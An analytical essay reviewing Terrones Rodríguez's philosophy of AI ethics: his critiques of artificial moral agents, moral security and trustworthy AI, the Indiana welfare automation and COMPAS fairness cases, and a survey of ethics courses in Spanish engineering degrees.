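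The singularity is Kurzweil's name for a period of extremely rapid technical growth, after which AI systems would design their own successors. Terrones describes the speed as infinite, although Kurzweil writes, in the passage Terrones quotes, that growth would stay finite. Terrones is wary of Kurzweil's confidence in the outcome. Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines, which Terrones sees as a sign of dogmatic faith that technology will solve most human problems.

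Terrones Rodríguez advises caution, which he takes from Jonas, and public debate about how AI affects human life. He says little about how to keep control of a superintelligent system. He describes Bostrom's proposal to give such a system ethical values as a response to the danger, but later doubts that engineers can give machines morality at all.

### Why he prefers human responsibility

Artificial moral intelligence (*inteligencia moral artificial*) would be a machine's ability to make moral decisions. Terrones Rodríguez writes that engineers could try to create it from the top down, by programming a moral theory into the machine, or from the bottom up, by letting the machine learn from experience. His main example of learning is LIDA, a computer model of human cognition that perceives a situation, directs its attention, chooses an action and learns from the result. It treats emotions as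 positive or negative values. Even LIDA's supporters admit that building a moral agent this way would be hard.

Terrones rejects the project for several reasons. A programming language cannot easily express a word like "happiness". He also thinks that machines, unlike moral agents, cannot reflect on their responsibility or justify what they do. He quotes the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, who compares machines to a small child following its parents' rules without considering the reasons. Finally, he argues that the project rests on four dogmas, which he takes from a list by Juan Jesús Álvarez: that the mind is a mechanism, that science is the only real knowledge, that only measurable things matter, and that a person is nothing more than matter.

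The first reason is stronger against programmed rules than against value learning. Hibbard does not need to define happiness, because modelled people rate whole futures in his system. Even if the attack on the four dogmas shows that a machine is not a person, the machine could still behave well or badly towards people.

Nath and Sahu reach a similar conclusion from Kant. In Terrones Rodríguez's account, they accept that engineers could want a machine to calculate which action best fits a set of principles, but deny that this would make it a moral agent, because moral action requires freedom and consciousness, which machines lack. Their argument is more plainly Kantian than Bostrom's or Hibbard's. Terrones Rodríguez distances his proposal from all five positions, but his case against artificial moral intelligence is close to Nath and Sahu's.

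Terrones Rodríguez proposes human responsibility as the alternative to building ethics into machines. As machines become more autonomous, he argues, it gets harder to tell a programmer's contribution from the machine's. His examples include AlphaZero, a chess system whose programmers could not supply every instruction, and the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. He concludes that responsibility has to guide the people who design and use AI, and he bases his account of responsible AI on this conclusion. In later work he similarly claims that people trust machines only because they trust other people.

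The best reply to him is that a capable system acting on its own needs good values no matter who is responsible for it. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, expects new kinds of agents that operate without direct human supervision. He argues that deploying artificial systems responsibly depends a great deal on whether they can respond to what matters ethically. If a self-driving car has half a second to react to someone in the road, what happens to that person depends on the car, whatever a court later decides about fault.

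Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain why ordinary good engineering may not be enough. Designers make toasters with bread in mind, and if someone puts cloth in one, the cloth may catch fire. A system that works across thousands of situations will encounter many that its designers never imagined. They cannot check its behaviour in each one beforehand, so they have to check its goals.

This reply does not require the machine to be conscious, free, or a moral agent in Kant's sense. It also leaves responsibility with humans, as Terrones wants. Hibbard holds the creators of advanced AI responsible whether or not the machine has intentions of its own, and Terrones reports this with approval. Giving a machine good values is then part of its designers' responsibility and cannot replace it.

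Terrones's work is more useful on the question of who should choose the values. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that society has no single ethical view for a machine to follow. Someone must decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Hibbard starts from a list of people that the designers draw up, has parents or guardians answer for young children, and chooses the formula himself. These are political decisions, and Terrones's citizen laboratories would be a reasonable place to discuss them. He could use the laboratories this way without accepting that the machine itself was moral.

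## Trustworthy AI, moral security and human dignity

"Trustworthy AI" is the European Union's name for AI that is lawful, ethical and technically robust. A group of experts appointed by the European Commission set out the requirements in guidelines published in 2019. In his 2024 article for *Revista de Filosofía*, Terrones Rodríguez argues that the usual discussion of safety, including the guidelines' section on it, neglects moral security (*seguridad moral*). A person has moral security if they can count on others to recognise and care for their dignity and interests.

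His argument has five steps:

1. Trust is a relation between people.
2. People trust an AI system only in a derived sense, because they trust those who design, run and supervise it.
3. Without security there can be no trust.
4. Security has a moral side as well as a technical and a legal one.
5. Trustworthy AI therefore has to protect human dignity.

### Trust and security

The first two steps come from a dispute in 2010 between the philosophers Joseph Pitt and S. D. Noam Cook. Pitt thinks that trust rests on promises, which require language and thought. A tool cannot make a promise, so he thinks it makes no sense to trust a technology. Cook starts from practice. He holds that people who deal with one another come to expect certain things, and that trust consists in meeting those expectations. In his view, promises grow out of trust rather than create it. Terrones is closer to Cook, but he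 takes from both the view that technology is a human affair. He also draws on Philip Nickel and colleagues for the idea that trust in technology is derived.

He also adopts a definition from research on organisations, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone else does, whether or not one can monitor or control them. This definition fits awkwardly with the third step, his claim that a morally secure environment must be guaranteed before AI can be trustworthy, because someone who had a guarantee would hardly need trust. The step works better if security means that a person's interests will still count when something goes wrong. A patient can trust a surgeon in this sense while knowing that the operation may fail.

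People also trust things that give them no security. Terrones complains that American courts had too much faith in a computer program. Moral security is therefore more plausible as a condition of deserved trust than of trust in general, though he does not distinguish between the two.

For the fourth step, he examines the guidelines' section on "technical robustness and safety", which covers prevention of harm, resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability and reproducible results. As legal support, he cites the right to "liberty and security" in the Spanish constitution, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But the Spanish article he quotes is about when the state may deprive someone of liberty, which has little to do with whether software resists attack. The Spanish word *seguridad* can mean either "safety" or "security", and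 the English version of his abstract uses "safety" in the title and "security" in the text.

His point doesn't depend on the word, though. A system can be accurate, well defended and legal and still degrade people. He acknowledges that the guidelines also include respect for fundamental rights, so his complaint is fair as a criticism of their idea of safety, but less so of the whole document.

### Disrespect and dignity

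Terrones takes the term "moral security" from the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale, who distinguishes a subjective kind from an objective one. In his account, the subjective kind depends on recognition of a person's position, needs and abilities, and produces a moral feeling. The objective kind belongs to a political community whose members and institutions practise esteem and care, and he extends it to include AI systems. One kind can exist without the other. For example, someone applying for a benefit might feel well treated by a polite chatbot while the agency behind it ignored her file.

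Terrones Rodríguez takes three kinds of harm from the German philosopher Axel Honneth, by way of Wolfendale: insult, humiliation and disrespect. These harms need not be physical. They injure the good opinion of themselves that people form through dealings with others.

Terrones thinks faith in technology makes these harms easy to miss. Evgeny Morozov, a Belarusian critic of the technology industry, uses "technological solutionism" for the habit of reducing complicated problems to simple ones that technology can fix. An official with this habit may overlook a humiliation because it does not show up in any figures. This explanation is plausible, but Terrones does not show that solutionism caused the failures he describes.

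In the last step, Terrones ties dignity to Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. He admits that philosophers still dispute the scope and practical purpose of dignity. In the title of an essay Terrones cites, Diego Gracia asks whether dignity is a useless concept, but Terrones uses the essay only for a point about the history of the word.

His shorter examples include machine translation that disadvantages women and the habit of giving robots white features, which Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal traced through stock pictures, chatbots and films such as *Ex Machina*. His *Enrahonar* article with Jiménez González is also about film. The *Revista de Filosofía* article, however, relies mainly on two American cases.

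### Welfare claims in Indiana

In *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse* (Scientific American, 2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes how Indiana automated and privatised its decisions about who could receive welfare. In late 2006 the governor, Mitch Daniels, signed a $1.16 billion contract with a group of companies that included IBM. About 1,500 state employees moved to private call centres. Caseworkers who had looked after particular families now took the next task in a queue, from anywhere in the state. The system could not distinguish an honest mistake from attempted fraud, so a forgotten signature counted as a possible crime. Indiana refused or ended benefits a million times in three years, 54 per cent more than in the previous three.

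Terrones uses the case to argue that applicants distrusted the state government, not the computer. He offers no interviews or surveys, but events fit his reading. Eubanks reports that angry citizens, legislators and local governments pressed Daniels to cancel the contract, which he did in 2009. Solutionism may explain the failure, but so may Daniels's promise to save a billion dollars over ten years, half of it by finding fraud and ineligible claimants.

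The case also probably did not involve AI. According to the Indiana Supreme Court (2016), which heard the later dispute between the state and IBM, the contract was for call centres, remote electronic access, paperless files and systems to combat fraud. None of these requires software that learns. The case is therefore good evidence about automation and outsourcing, but only indirect evidence about AI.

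The harm is well documented. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) compares the two-thirds of counties where IBM processed applications with the rest. This is a better test than counting refusals, which can rise simply because more people apply. A year after automation, enrolment had fallen by 15 per cent in food stamps, 24 per cent in cash assistance and 4 per cent in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Among those already receiving benefits, needier people were more likely to drop out.

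Existing law dealt with part of this. In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), decided by the Indiana Supreme Court, applicants challenged notices that gave reasons such as "Failure to cooperate in verifying income" without saying which document was missing. The court held that such notices violated their constitutional right to due process, because people could not check or contest a decision they did not understand. It also held that Sheila Perdue, a disabled applicant, was entitled to reasonable help in applying, though not necessarily to her own caseworker. But it allowed the state to keep denying food stamps to people who failed to cooperate.

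### COMPAS and the meaning of a fair score

COMPAS is a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Terrones conflates two findings when he writes that the news organisation ProPublica found that black people received higher risk scores than white people, with "double the probability".

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with new arrests over the next two years, counting both medium and high scores as "higher risk". The table gives the results for black and white defendants. The full sample of 7,214 people also included other groups.

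| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those scored higher risk | 63% | 59% |

The doubling is in the first row, which covers mistakes about people who did not reoffend. ProPublica found a smaller gap in the scores. After allowing for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending, black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score. Terrones also writes about judicial decisions made with the help of COMPAS, but this analysis did not measure how judges used the scores.

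Northpointe, the developer, replied that these figures ignored the groups' different rates of reoffending, and repeated the point in *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant. Northpointe instead tested whether a higher-risk score meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. The last row shows that it roughly did, and ProPublica accepted this.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two sides could not both have what they wanted. For any group,

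FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of those scored higher risk who reoffend. FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the program scores as low risk, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom it scores as higher risk. In the Broward data, p was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones. If PPV were 60 per cent and FNR 35 per cent for both groups, the formula would give an FPR of 45 per cent for black defendants and 28 per cent for white ones.

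*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right. However, the arithmetic does not show that the result is acceptable. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and shows that unequal errors can lead to harsher penalties for one group when courts punish people for high scores.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, question the data. Arrest records show whom the police arrested rather than who committed crimes, so part of the gap between 51 and 39 per cent may come from policing. They also find that models like COMPAS make the racial bias in the data worse, and that correcting for it need not make predictions less accurate in the sense that matters. Their work supports Terrones's charge of racial bias better than the figure he cites does. He mentions none of the replies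 to ProPublica, although the developer's and Chouldechova's had appeared several years before he wrote.

### What moral security adds

A sceptic could say that due process and anti-discrimination law already cover these cases. The first article of the Charter he cites for the right to security declares human dignity inviolable. On discrimination, moral security adds little to what a lawyer could already argue, and a court can enforce a legal right.

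It adds more where officials humiliate people without breaking the law. In Indiana, respect for dignity would have meant treating a missing signature as a mistake until there was evidence of something worse, naming the missing document, and letting applicants speak to someone who knew their case. The court required the state to name the missing document but declined to require a caseworker. It ruled more than two years after the governor had cancelled the contract, whereas designers could have considered all three measures at the start.

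Dignity is much less helpful with COMPAS. It belongs to each person, while both tests of fairness compare groups, so a designer cannot use it to decide which error rate to make equal. It does raise the prior question of whether a court may keep someone in jail partly because people with similar records were arrested again. A Kantian might well object that this uses the defendant merely as a means to public safety. But judges also make predictions without software, and Terrones does not say whether the objection would apply to those predictions.

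The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses part of his complaint. It classes as high-risk some police tools for assessing the risk of reoffending and the systems public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. It also requires public bodies to assess how such systems affect fundamental rights. This goes well beyond technical safety, but because the Act works through rights and procedures, it would do little for someone if a system's treatment of them was insulting but infringed no right.

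### Trust in AI agents

Derived trust describes the Indiana system well because that system followed procedures people had laid down, but it describes AI agents less well. An agent carries out a task of many steps by itself, such as writing and testing a program for several hours with nobody watching. Even an honest and careful developer may not know what the agent will do during that time, so a user needs evidence about the agent's own behaviour, from tests or past tasks, as well as confidence in the company.

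Terrones can reply that this is reliance rather than trust, since only people can answer for what happened. That is a reasonable use of the word, and it keeps responsibility with people, as he wants. But his sources fit agents less well than they fit the earlier case. An agent can now produce the words of a promise, so Pitt would have to base his argument on the thought behind them. Cook's account starts from expectations formed in practice, which people can also form about an agent they have used for months, although the agent may expect nothing of them in return. Terrones also adopts a definition of trust as being vulnerable to what another party does without being able to control it, which describes the user's position rather well.

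### Ethics for engineers

If trust in AI comes from trust in the people who build it, their education matters. Terrones Rodríguez and Rocha Bernardi point out that neither the European guidelines nor Spain's national AI strategy has a specific plan for teaching ethics. To see what Spanish engineers learn, they searched AI-related bachelor's and master's degrees at Spain's public universities, fifty in all, for courses whose titles suggested ethics.

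They report such courses at 19 universities and sort 44 entries into three groups. Thirty are deontological, meaning here that they deal mainly with professional codes and rules. Seven discuss the social problems of AI and are classed as applied ethics. These are taught at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, Carlos III University of Madrid, Jaume I University and the universities of Barcelona, Girona and Granada. The other seven have "ethics" or a similar word in the title but no moral philosophy in the syllabus. Several of these are courses in "ethical hacking", which is breaking into computer systems with permission to find their weaknesses.

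The count is rough. A search by title misses ethics taught inside other courses. The list counts a course once for each degree that includes it, so "Ethical and social aspects" at the Technical University of Madrid appears five times. It names 20 universities, not 19, and the percentages in the chart fit 48 entries, not 44. "Deontology and professionalism" at the Polytechnic University of Valencia is in the deontological group for one degree and the name-only group for another. The main finding, that rules and law dominate, would probably hold after a recount, but the exact proportions are unreliable.

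The authors accept that professional codes are useful, but object that a code sets out what engineers may do without prompting them to ask whether its rules are good. They borrow Joseph Herkert's distinction between microethics, which concerns an individual engineer's decisions, and macroethics, which concerns the effects of technology on society, and want macroethics to be taught more. An engineer working on benefit claims would then learn to ask what claimants need and to treat them as people with a say in the design. This teaching would be based on Cortina's civic ethics, a minimum that people with different ideas of a good life can share: freedom, equality, solidarity, active respect and willingness to talk.

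They offer as a model the Ethos Living Lab, which philosophers at the University of Valencia started in late 2018 to bring students and staff together with the city's professional associations. They give no syllabus or number of teaching hours, and they did not test whether engineers who take such courses later build systems that treat people better.
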